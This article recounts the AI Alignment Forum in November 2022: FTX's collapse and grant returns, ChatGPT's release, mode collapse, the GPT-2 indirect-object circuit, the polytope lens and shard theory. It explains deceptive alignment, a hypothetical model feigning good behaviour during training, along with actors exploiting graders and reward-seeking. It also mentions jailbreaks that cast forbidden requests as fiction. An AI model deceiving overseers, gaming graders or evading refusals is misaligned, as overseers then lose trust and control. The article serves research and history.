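# The AI Alignment Forum in November 2022

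## The forum, the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers post and discuss technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It opened under that name on 29 October 2018 and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. Its founders thought immediate publication and voting by readers would serve a young field better than journals and conferences.

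Few people could post directly on the forum. In the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of an FAQ from 2021, the administrators counted 50 to 100 members who could publish without review. A job in alignment research did not guarantee membership. Everyone else could submit a post for approval, or publish on LessWrong, a larger site for essays on reasoning and AI, and hope that a member promoted it. The LessWrong team runs both sites on one database, and every forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Replying to one of the membership policy's critics under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said that the forum accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people in rounds. The forum's posts in any month therefore reflect what a small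 group thought worth reading and are not a survey of the field.

Much of the argument about FTX took place on the EA Forum, which shares its code with LessWrong but has its own posts and readers. It is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement has long treated AI risk as one of its leading causes.

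Five groups did the technical work that people still associate with November 2022:

- Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, traced the circuit that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses to work out which name comes next in a sentence.
- Conjecture, a company in London, proposed describing neural networks by polytopes, regions within which a network acts as a single linear map. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open language models, according to the EA Forum.
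- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit under Paul Christiano, worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs on which a model gives a familiar output for an unfamiliar internal reason.
- DeepMind's alignment team examined the "sharp left turn", a hypothesised jump in capabilities that alignment methods fail to survive.
- Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, on which training leaves a system with many learned influences, each active in some contexts and not in others.

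### Language models, RLHF and deceptive alignment

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Engineers feed it an enormous amount of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever word, or piece of a word, comes next. In symbols, they minimise the average of −log p(next word | preceding text), which is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. If "Tuesday" follows some phrase a tenth of the time, the best prediction is 10%, and a model that is certain of "Tuesday" is penalised the other nine times out of ten. This stage produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because its training text also includes lists of questions.

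Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn that predictor into an assistant. People pick the better of two outputs, many times over, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the base model. The reward model scores each output separately, so there is no bonus for variety. Apart from the penalty, nothing discourages the language model from giving the single best-scoring answer every time.

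Raters can see what a model does but have to guess why. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it pursues later. Suppose training has left a model with a goal its developers never intended, and the model understands that it is in training and that acting on the goal now would lead the developers to train the goal away. It would then do best to give the answers raters like and wait. Its scores would look the same as those of a model that had the intended goal. In 2022 this was a prediction from theory, but it explains why so many people on the forum wanted to look inside models, or to predict which goals training produces, even when the outputs seemed fine.

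### The month by date

The dates below come from the posts and from GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end for LessWrong that lists posts by publication time.

- 8 November: Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), in which the pseudonymous researcher janus described the repetitive habits of a tuned OpenAI model.
- 19 November: janus's correction to that post.
- 23 November: Conjecture's review of its own first eight months.
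- 28 November: "The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable", on reading meaning directly off a model's weights.
- 28 November: "Searching for Search", from GreaterWrong's *Conjecture (org)* list, on whether models run search procedures internally.
- 29 November: "Alignment allows 'nonrobust' decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading", Turner's argument from shard theory.
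- 29 November: "Why Would AI 'Aim' To Defeat Humanity?", by Holden Karnofsky.
- 29 November: "Distinguishing test from training", by Nate Soares, on why good behaviour in training may not carry over.
- 30 November: "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves", on sudden jumps in what a network has learned.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. He had pledged most of his fortune from it to effective altruist causes. On 2 November 2022, the trade news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX stopped paying them on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. In the confusion, somebody siphoned off more than $500 million of what remained, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Sadly, FTX*. Nobody outside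 the company knew exactly what had happened at the time, so the posts from that week are hedged. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The staff of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm that paid for AI safety work, resigned in an open letter on Thursday 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. They expected many grants they had already promised to go unpaid.

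The sums were large for such a small field. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists $500 million for the AI developer Anthropic, $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety, $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for ARC. The Anthropic money was an investment, so the bankruptcy estate inherited shares it could sell. The rest was mostly grants, and people at the recipient organisations told reporters anonymously that they feared "clawback", a legal demand by the estate to return money. In September, the fund had also announced an AI Worldview Prize, with awards of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's views on the future of AI. The contest ended when the fund collapsed. Bankman-Fried had also personally invested in Conjecture. The wiki that hosts a *Timeline of FTX collapse* carries a notice that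 a Future Fund programme had paid for other pages on the site.

Late on 10 November, Evan Hubinger posted *We must be very clear* (2022) on the EA Forum, the first widely read response from an alignment researcher. It called on everyone with a public platform to condemn fraud committed for good causes. Hubinger argued as a committed utilitarian, someone who judges acts by their total consequences. People easily persuade themselves that seizing money or power is for everyone's benefit, so such a conclusion deserves suspicion even when it looks sound. Others can also cooperate with a person who credibly commits never to defraud anyone. And if FTX had committed fraud, the damage would probably outweigh all the good its donations had done.

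One commenter on the EA Forum replied that these advantages were surely not infinite, and that a few billion dollars is quite a lot. Lukas Gloor answered that they need not be infinite, because the commitment only has to do better than the alternative across the situations a person expects to face. He argued that someone whose gamble could ruin a whole movement's reputation can never be confident enough of escaping detection. That seems right, though the prohibition still depends on an estimate.

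Hubinger posted the same text on LessWrong, where readers had different complaints. Some disliked a title that began with "we must", which sounded to them like a declaration on behalf of a group. Others asked why a site about reasoning should answer for effective altruism. Hubinger replied that the post stated a personal view throughout. The disagreement in these exchanges was over who had to say anything about fraud, which nobody defended.

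Condemnation was easy, as several commenters noted, but grantees also had to decide whether to give the money back. In *IMPCO don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* (2022), posted on the EA Forum on 12 November, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, told them they had no obligation to return payment for work already done. He compared them to the electricity company that had supplied FTX, or a plumber who had worked on its building. Nobody expected either to refund its fees, he argued, and people asked charity workers to do so mainly because they might listen. Yudkowsky did find one counter-argument strong. If FTX had cheated to fund good works, returning the money would leave the next person who tried this with no hope of success. But he thought the burden of returning it should fall on people who could afford it.

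A later contributor to the EA Forum, who described themselves as an outsider to the movement, thought this left out the simpler case of unspent grant money. They argued that this money belonged to FTX's customers and that grantees should set it aside until the bankruptcy court asked for it. A warning soon appeared on the post that acting on such advice without consulting a lawyer could be a serious mistake. The two positions are closer than their tone suggests, since the earlier one mostly concerns wages already earned, not unspent money.

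On 15 November Christiano commented under Hubinger's post that ARC believed its $1.25 million in FTX funding belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors, and would return it once it was clear how. Christiano called the decision easy for ARC, which had spent little of the money and had other willing donors, and harder for groups that had already spent theirs. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) records that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, recommended a grant of the same size to ARC that month, though its stated purpose was general support and it followed an earlier grant in March.

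The Alignment Forum itself carried little of this. The nearest thing to an FTX post there is probably the review by Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, published on 23 November, which never names the company. They judged that most of their work had made no meaningful progress on alignment and that the practical use of their polytope research was so far "negligible". They regretted spending months making research legible to funders. They wrote that alignment funding was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", and that they would now build commercial products under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and look more to venture capital. Since they dated the shortage to before the collapse, FTX can explain only part of this change. Ben Pace, commenting on the forum, worried that products might be "the beginning of the end", because profitability could take three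 to five years of concentrated effort and success would advertise how lucrative machine learning is.

The estate's claims took more than a year to work through. The estate announced a procedure for voluntary returns, and commenters under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised grantees to see a bankruptcy lawyer first, and perhaps a tax lawyer. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022, later updated) records that ARC returned its grant less legal and administrative expenses. Christiano dated the payment to November 2023. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a former adviser to the Future Fund, recalls in *Personal reflections on FTX* that the bankruptcy settlement involving Effective Ventures, the charity behind several of the movement's main projects, was complete by that December. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is a small grantee's account of still holding $6,000 of unspent grant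 money after the legal obligation to return it had lapsed in 2024. The grantee could not get an answer from the estate and concluded that the money should go to the victims or to another cause.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot it had trained with RLHF, on Wednesday 30 November. GreaterWrong's list of that day's LessWrong posts has no title containing "ChatGPT". The list also covers the Alignment Forum, whose posts appear on LessWrong automatically. The day's posts included the one on S-curves, a tabletop game about AI takeover and a link to a live interview with Bankman-Fried.

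The reaction to ChatGPT came in December. "Did ChatGPT just gaslight me?" was posted at 5:41 UTC on the 1st, and a link to OpenAI's announcement and a set of first impressions followed that afternoon. On 2 December Mowshowitz published "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day", a collection of tricks users had found within hours to get round the model's refusals, mostly by presenting a forbidden request as fiction or pretence. The post now has 242 points on GreaterWrong, compared with 206 for Redwood Research's main methods post of the same week. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users, as quoted in TWiT's *The Best Part is the Grease* (2022).

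Responses that involved more research took a little longer. On 5 December Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, linked to an essay giving reasons for optimism about OpenAI's approach, and Matthew Barnett posted revised forecasts for AI progress. GreaterWrong lists both posts under that date, though neither title mentions ChatGPT. On 6 December Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman proposed a defence against jailbreaks in a post that GreaterWrong lists as "Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking". A second copy of the model, prompted to act as a suspicious Yudkowsky, would vet each request before it reached the chatbot.

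### What the forum already thought about tuned models

Three weeks before ChatGPT came out, *Mysteries of mode collapse* described odd patterns in the outputs of tuned models. In it, janus compared davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The term "mode collapse", which janus borrowed from a similar fault in image generators, here means a drastic bias towards particular outputs.

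When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, often giving each successive word more than 99% probability, while davinci's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-002 favoured some numbers even when told that a fair die had produced the result. Its distribution became much more uniform when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter.

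Raising the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, did not undo the effect of tuning, as it should have if tuning had merely lowered the effective temperature. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the model still headed for its stock answer until the text became incoherent. janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of a reply and let the model continue. The model would accommodate the change, then drift back towards its original answer, in one case ending with the same final sentence, word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors.

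janus blamed RLHF, and the reasoning was respectable. Prediction training rewards a model for spreading its probability as widely as the evidence warrants, and reinforcement learning rewards it for finding whatever scores best. There were precedents, too. OpenAI had once pushed a summarising model so hard against its reward model that every summary came out in one template, complete with the misspelling "postponees". Christiano had told janus about another OpenAI model, trained to produce positive sentiment, which steered every story towards a wedding party.

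OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus announced this on 19 November in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after hearing it from several credible sources, and removed "due to RLHF" from the original post's title. OpenAI had mentioned using a "similar but slightly different" method in a side note to a blog post. janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and apologised for spreading the error. OpenAI later described the method as supervised training on answers written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven. Human ratings had therefore still shaped the model, but janus had been wrong to attribute its behaviour to reinforcement learning.

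*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a direct comparison published in March 2023, reports that mode collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF-trained model, and that RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than base models. The paper describes its experiments as early, but they do rule out RLHF as the only cause of mode collapse.

The observation has held up better than its first explanation. When researchers collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in 2023, more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. Others sampled 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that the collapse grew worse from one version to the next. In his overview, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Gwern Branwen attributes the loss of variety to instruction tuning as well as RLHF. One effect he lists is that chatbots will hardly write a poem that doesn't rhyme.

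Some of the narrowing is deliberate. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, its developers want it to answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" on the fifth. This justifies narrowing on questions of fact, but much less so for jokes, stories and dice rolls, where the user has asked for a spread of answers. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), one of the later papers in Branwen's *'AI mode collapse' directory*, recovers some of the lost variety by asking the model to write out several answers at once, with a probability for each.

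## How a language model computes: the indirect-object circuit and the polytope lens

janus studied text-davinci-002 by sampling its answers, and the mistaken theory about RLHF shows how easily that method goes wrong about causes. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the causes directly, by working out what algorithm a trained network's internal numbers carry out. Until 2022 researchers had mostly done this in detail for toy models. On 1 November of that year Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced one behaviour from input to output in GPT-2 small, a real if modest language model.

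The task is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". A simple rule solves the task: list the names, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one left.

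### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. For each word position, it keeps a vector of numbers that the heads read from and add to. At a given position, a head forms a "query", compares it with a "key" at each earlier position, and copies information mainly from the positions whose keys match. The model's other main components, called MLPs, process each position separately.

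The circuit uses 26 of the 144 heads. On the example sentence it works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John". Induction heads find the same place by a detour. Earlier heads have left a note on the word after the first "John", recording which word came before it, and the induction heads match that note. Both kinds of head then mark the second "John" as a repeat.
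2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") pick up this mark and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which makes them attend less to "John".
3. The name-mover heads, also at "to", look back over the names, attend mostly to "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads limit the model's loss when it makes confident mistakes.

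The mark on the second "John" mostly encodes a location, so it is closer to "avoid the name at that position" than to "avoid John". When the team altered the position information coming out of the duplicate-token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, it fell under 8% as much.

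### Path patching and the choice of average

A head can affect the output directly or through other heads, and removing it disrupts both effects at once. Path patching, the paper's main technique, separates them. The researchers run the model on the original sentence, but along one chosen route they replace the head's output with its output on a matching sentence that has three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They then recompute everything beyond the end of that route. If the logit difference drops sharply, the route carried information about which name to give.

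The team began at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads with a large direct effect in favour of the right name, which they called name movers. Four other heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, strongly affected the name movers' queries. They then traced the inputs to those four and found the duplicate-token and induction heads. At each stage they checked that the heads did what their labels implied. For example, when fed a name, each name mover ranked it among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

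Setting an ablated head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its usual value, so the team substituted an average. At first they averaged over ordinary task sentences, and ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect, even though both are essential to the task. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so the average still carried the information that *some* name had occurred twice. The team removed that information by averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

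### Three criteria, one of them failed

What counts as a correct explanation of a network was an open question, and ARC was looking for a formal answer. Wang and colleagues settled for three measurable criteria. Here F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit, run with the output of each head outside it replaced by that head's average output.

- Faithfulness: the circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, which means that the circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.
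- Completeness: the two should still match after the same damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every head should matter. For each one there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well makes a clear difference.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model contained two identical copies of a mechanism, either of which could do the task. A circuit that included only one copy would get a perfect score for faithfulness. But if that copy were removed from both the model and the circuit, the model could still do the task and the circuit could not, which would show that the circuit was incomplete.

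Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness held when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes. It failed when they used an algorithm to search for the most damaging set, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not say what they had in common. The circuit evidently leaves out some of the ways GPT-2 small finds the name.

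The paper also reports a cruder circuit, without the negative and backup heads, whose average was within 0.1 of the model's. It beat the full circuit on faithfulness but did worse on random removals. The damaging sets found by search broke both circuits about equally badly. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes the whole mechanism.

### The backup heads

When the team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, seemed to have taken over. The team suggested that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

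Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. Suppose a head always pushes against "Mary" in proportion to how hard the name movers push for her. Removing the name movers then removes its opposition too, so the score falls less than expected, although nothing has switched on. To test this, they varied the strength of the signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of the ten heads in the circuit that their method could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the name movers in this way. Most of the apparent repair therefore probably came from behavior that was already present before the removal, though three heads remain unexplained.

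### Doubts from the authors and reviewers

The authors called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability", because they had picked a crisp, rule-like behaviour that they expected to be able to explain. Most of what a language model does may consist of many small, overlapping heuristics, and success on this task is poor evidence that those can be explained too. The authors also didn't study the MLPs. Knocking out every MLP after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so they matter, but the circuit doesn't explain how.

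The paper's conference reviewers wanted a more critical discussion of its limitations and said some claims were overstated or poorly supported. One reviewer objected to judging the circuit by its average logit difference. A circuit that scores too high on some sentences and too low on others can match the model's average without matching its behaviour on individual sentences.

One of the authors later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Redwood had developed. The tester specifies which information each component is supposed to use, then replaces everything else with activations from other, randomly chosen sentences. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should survive. When the MLPs could carry any information along the circuit's paths, 50% of the logit difference survived. When the test kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, 22%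 survived. Results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The 50% and 22% figures are both far below 87%, and the later paper supports the idea that the looser method overstated how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

### Where the model goes wrong

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but one of them used it to find them after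 only an hour of thought.

The prediction held for the model, but the circuit behaves differently. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the model and the circuit on sentences that repeat both names. The model's logit difference fell to 2.12, while the circuit's was 2.72. When "Mary" occurred three times, the figures were 1.23 and 3.17. The researchers traced the circuit's advantage to the knockout procedure. This procedure, which isn't applied to the full model, leaves the second "John" as the only word with a working path into the duplicate-detecting heads, so the circuit always rules out "John".

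GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary sentences. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that the model got 1.348% of about 9 million sentences wrong, using half of the original templates. The failures were concentrated on particular names. The average logit difference was close to zero when Lisa was the giver and Katie was the recipient.

In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether the published circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. The circuit agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong; on the rest, the circuit gave the correct name. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the model's errors. The choice of ablation again mattered. By a normalised measure, the published circuit kept 96% of the logit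 difference when averages replaced the missing heads, and 64% when activations from other sentences replaced them.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the circuit was missing. Adding 63 nodes, each a head at a particular position, raised the share of errors reproduced on fresh sentences from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same shape reproduced at most 41.3% of errors. Part of the missing computation concerns the object being given. Replacing the information from the object word with information from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. One of the circuit's authors had suspected something like this in 2022, noting that a dog is also a plausible recipient after "gave a bone to".

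The indirect-object circuit, the best known in the field, mostly describes cases in which the model behaves correctly. That makes it less useful for safety, because people inspecting a model usually want to know why it misbehaves.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether other models solve the task in the same way. It compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differ from one another only in random seed. The researchers took pairs of sentences with different answers and swapped the outputs of heads at the last word, to find the fewest heads that could switch the answer. To succeed more than 90% of the time, they had to swap three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. At a threshold of 95%, two of those five models needed a third head.

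The three heads in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads in the 2022 circuit, which is good independent support for that part of the original work. In each of the other models, one head is in layer 8 and the other is in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. The models probably share a broad strategy, but a circuit diagram for one doesn't describe the others.

### The polytope lens

Wang and colleagues took attention heads as their units. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) at Conjecture questioned whether researchers had been using the right units. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, they argued for polytopes, the regions within which a network is affine (linear apart from an added constant). They posted the work on the Alignment Forum on 23 September, and the preprint followed in late November.

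A network with two neurons is enough to show the idea. Each neuron is a ReLU, which passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise gives zero. Let the inputs be x and y, let neuron 1 compute ReLU(x) and neuron 2 compute ReLU(x + y − 1), and let the output be the first plus twice the second. The lines x = 0 and x + y = 1 cut the plane into four regions:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output in that region |
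|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3x + 2y − 2 |
| on | off | x |
| off | on | 2x + 2y − 2 |
| off | off | 0 |

The network is affine inside each region, so all the nonlinearity is at the boundaries. More neurons add more boundaries, and boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. Each region is labeled by the list of which neurons are on, which is two bits long here.

Conjecture's case for polytopes starts with the problems of using neurons or directions instead. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that reacts to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers had therefore moved to directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and took the length of the vector as the strength of a feature. But in a nonlinear network, changing the length can also change the meaning. In the example above, the point (1, −0.5)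 gives an output of 1. Tripling it to (3, −1.5) keeps the direction the same but gives an output of 4, because neuron 2 switches on. In InceptionV1, scaling up the internal activations for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah". A theory of directions therefore has to include the range over which each direction keeps its meaning, and Black and colleagues hoped that polytope boundaries would supply those limits.

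They tested three predictions, with mixed results.

If regions are the units of meaning, nearby activations should share a meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* found clusters of activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, most of which had a single theme, such as one type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the on/off codes alone also worked. But 64 directions extracted from a layer of GPT-2 small were largely single-themed too, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer regions over directions. A commenter added that anyone would expect similar inputs to land near each other.

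Boundaries should also be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and the gap widened in later layers. The effect was small but statistically significant (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶).

Finally, the model's predictions should change where a scaled activation crosses many boundaries, but this mostly did not hold. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and zero, while many predictions changed far from zero, where boundaries were sparse.

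The most serious objection is that there are far too many polytopes to interpret. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each on/off pattern defines one convex polytope, so N ReLU neurons give at most 2^N polytopes. One layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and 2^3072 is roughly 10^925. Most of those patterns could never occur, but the number that can occur still grows exponentially. Black and colleagues proposed interpreting groups of similar patterns instead.

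One commenter asked how regions would help someone add what sunny photographs have in common to a photograph of a duck, which with directions is done by adding two vectors. Sharkey, who led the work jointly with Black, replied that a cluster may contain several features at once and that clustering cannot separate them. Another commenter pointed out that transformers rescale their vectors before each layer uses them, which ought to favour meanings that stay the same when a vector's length changes. Sharkey thought that was reasonable too.

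### Directions after 2022, and regions again in 2026

Conjecture's November review shows that the company itself soon judged the practical use of this research negligible. In December 2022 Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported early results with the sparse autoencoder, a method based on directions. As *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this is a second network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of a language model. Its middle layer is large, but only a few units there may be active at a time, which tends to make each unit represent one recurring pattern. Each unit contributes a fixed direction, so a researcher can read an activation as a short sum of features, a decomposition that polytopes did not provide. The method became the field's standard tool for decomposing activations. Sharkey was later a corresponding author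 of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a large multi-author review.

Later work made the idea of regions more manageable. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activations of two language models into at most 32,000 overlapping clouds, each with a centre and ten directions. An activation is then described as a location plus a local offset. The paper found that 75% of the sparse-autoencoder features active on a given text were not directly interpretable from that text. Pushing a model's activations towards the centre of a cloud usually steered its output better than sparse-autoencoder features did, typically by a factor of two on the paper's combined measure of coherence and fit to the concept. The result supports Conjecture's view that location matters as well as direction, but it is not evidence for polytopes, because the clouds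 are based on where activations cluster rather than on where neurons switch on and off.

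## Which goals a trained system acquires and keeps: shard theory and the sharp left turn

A complete map of a network's circuits would explain what the network does now, but developers also want to know which goals training will give a system and whether it will still behave well once it becomes far more capable. Turner and Pope developed shard theory to predict how goals form. The sharp left turn, an idea from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a reason to fear that good behaviour will not last.

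### Reward as a chisel

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to reward. Turner had argued earlier in 2022 that the trained system need not have reward as its goal, because the goals it ends up with depend on which of its computations were active when the reward arrived.

Shards are the context-dependent influences on decisions that this process leaves behind. Turner's main example is a person who values candy. On this account, years of reward have given the person a few thousand small rules. One rule makes the person grab candy when it is in view. Another makes getting candy a subgoal when the person is hungry and low on sugar and the current plan puts candy within reach. A third makes the person salivate when they are hungry and someone says "candy". Someone who lost the salivation rule would still value candy, so a value can survive a good deal of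 imprecision. In symbols, the person's policy is a function π: C → A from mental contexts to actions, and the candy shard is a part of π. The shard need not produce any number that a planner could maximise.

People do seem to work somewhat like this. Most know that cocaine would be intensely rewarding but avoid it because they don't want to become addicted.

Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC in December 2022, split shard theory into nine theses and had reservations about each. The theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Chan also thought Turner had underrated the chance that a system would learn to pursue reward itself. Training a system on more tasks leaves fewer stand-ins that correlate perfectly with reward, so it should favour systems that pursue reward directly.

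Turner answered in the comments that training can only reinforce what a system has done. Suppose AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 exact actions. A true reward maximiser would use the glitch, but AlphaStar would almost certainly never stumble on it, so training would never teach AlphaStar to use it. This rules out perfect reward maximisers, but not a weaker form of Chan's argument, in which systems come to pursue something close to reward. Turner gave a 2–5% chance that agents would decide mainly by some close correlate of reward, and about a 60% chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake. The lower estimate looks less plausible now that Christiano, in 2026, thinks the evidence increasingly points to reward-seeking models.

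### Turner's case against graders

In the second half of November, Turner used this picture to argue against a family of alignment proposals. These proposals combine an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which scores them, and aim to make high scores the actor's goal. Turner and Garrett Baker began the argument in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), and Turner completed it in two more posts. Pope's visible contribution to the series was commenting on drafts of the first and last posts.

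If a plan's score is its true value plus an error, picking the highest score favours plans with large positive errors, an effect known as the optimiser's curse. Among equally good plans with normally distributed errors, the winner of three is overrated by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the winner of a million by about 4.9. Errors like these grow slowly with the number of plans and would do limited harm. Turner was worried about rarer plans that make the grader fail completely, such as a sequence of events that would manipulate any human judge into writing down an enormous number. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans to search, which could include even very rare ones.

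Turner also thought that nobody will build a grader without such holes. He was about 95% confident that no trained grader will be secure against an equally smart actor, and 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. The problem seemed just as hard for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for human values in general, so Turner concluded that the design was at fault. One commenter on Turner's post proposed a more careful judge, who would spend nearly all of a 5,000-year evaluation improving their own judgement and then decline to look at any plan they couldn't safely assess. Turner replied that anything short of a perfectly robust procedure gets hacked, which mostly restates the premise. Another commenter objected that if searching for high-scoring plans works well, people will build systems that do it, and somebody will have to make those systems safe.

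Turner's alternative was to give the agent the value itself. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about what she would *evaluate* as hard work, or make him care about hard work. If he cares about her evaluation and is clever enough, he studies her judgement for weaknesses, and may find that scribbling certain runes on a blackboard earns a rating of ten million. If he cares about hard work, he still evaluates plans, but a high evaluation isn't his goal. Turner called an agent that seeks high ratings a grader-optimiser. After readers took this for an attack on every use of a grader, he added a note in December that he meant agents that mainly or only optimise the grader's output.

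Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, could not see how to draw the distinction. The last of the three posts includes a code sketch of an agent that values diamonds. The agent starts with an empty plan, samples five changes at a time, keeps a change if its diamond shard rates the predicted result more highly, and stops when it finds no improvement. Shah thought this looked like a standard planner optimizing a grader's output. He asked for a definition that would exclude Turner's own design but cover the proposals Turner rejected, including approval-directed agents (which choose whatever action an overseer would rate highest) and debate (in which AIs argue before a judge).

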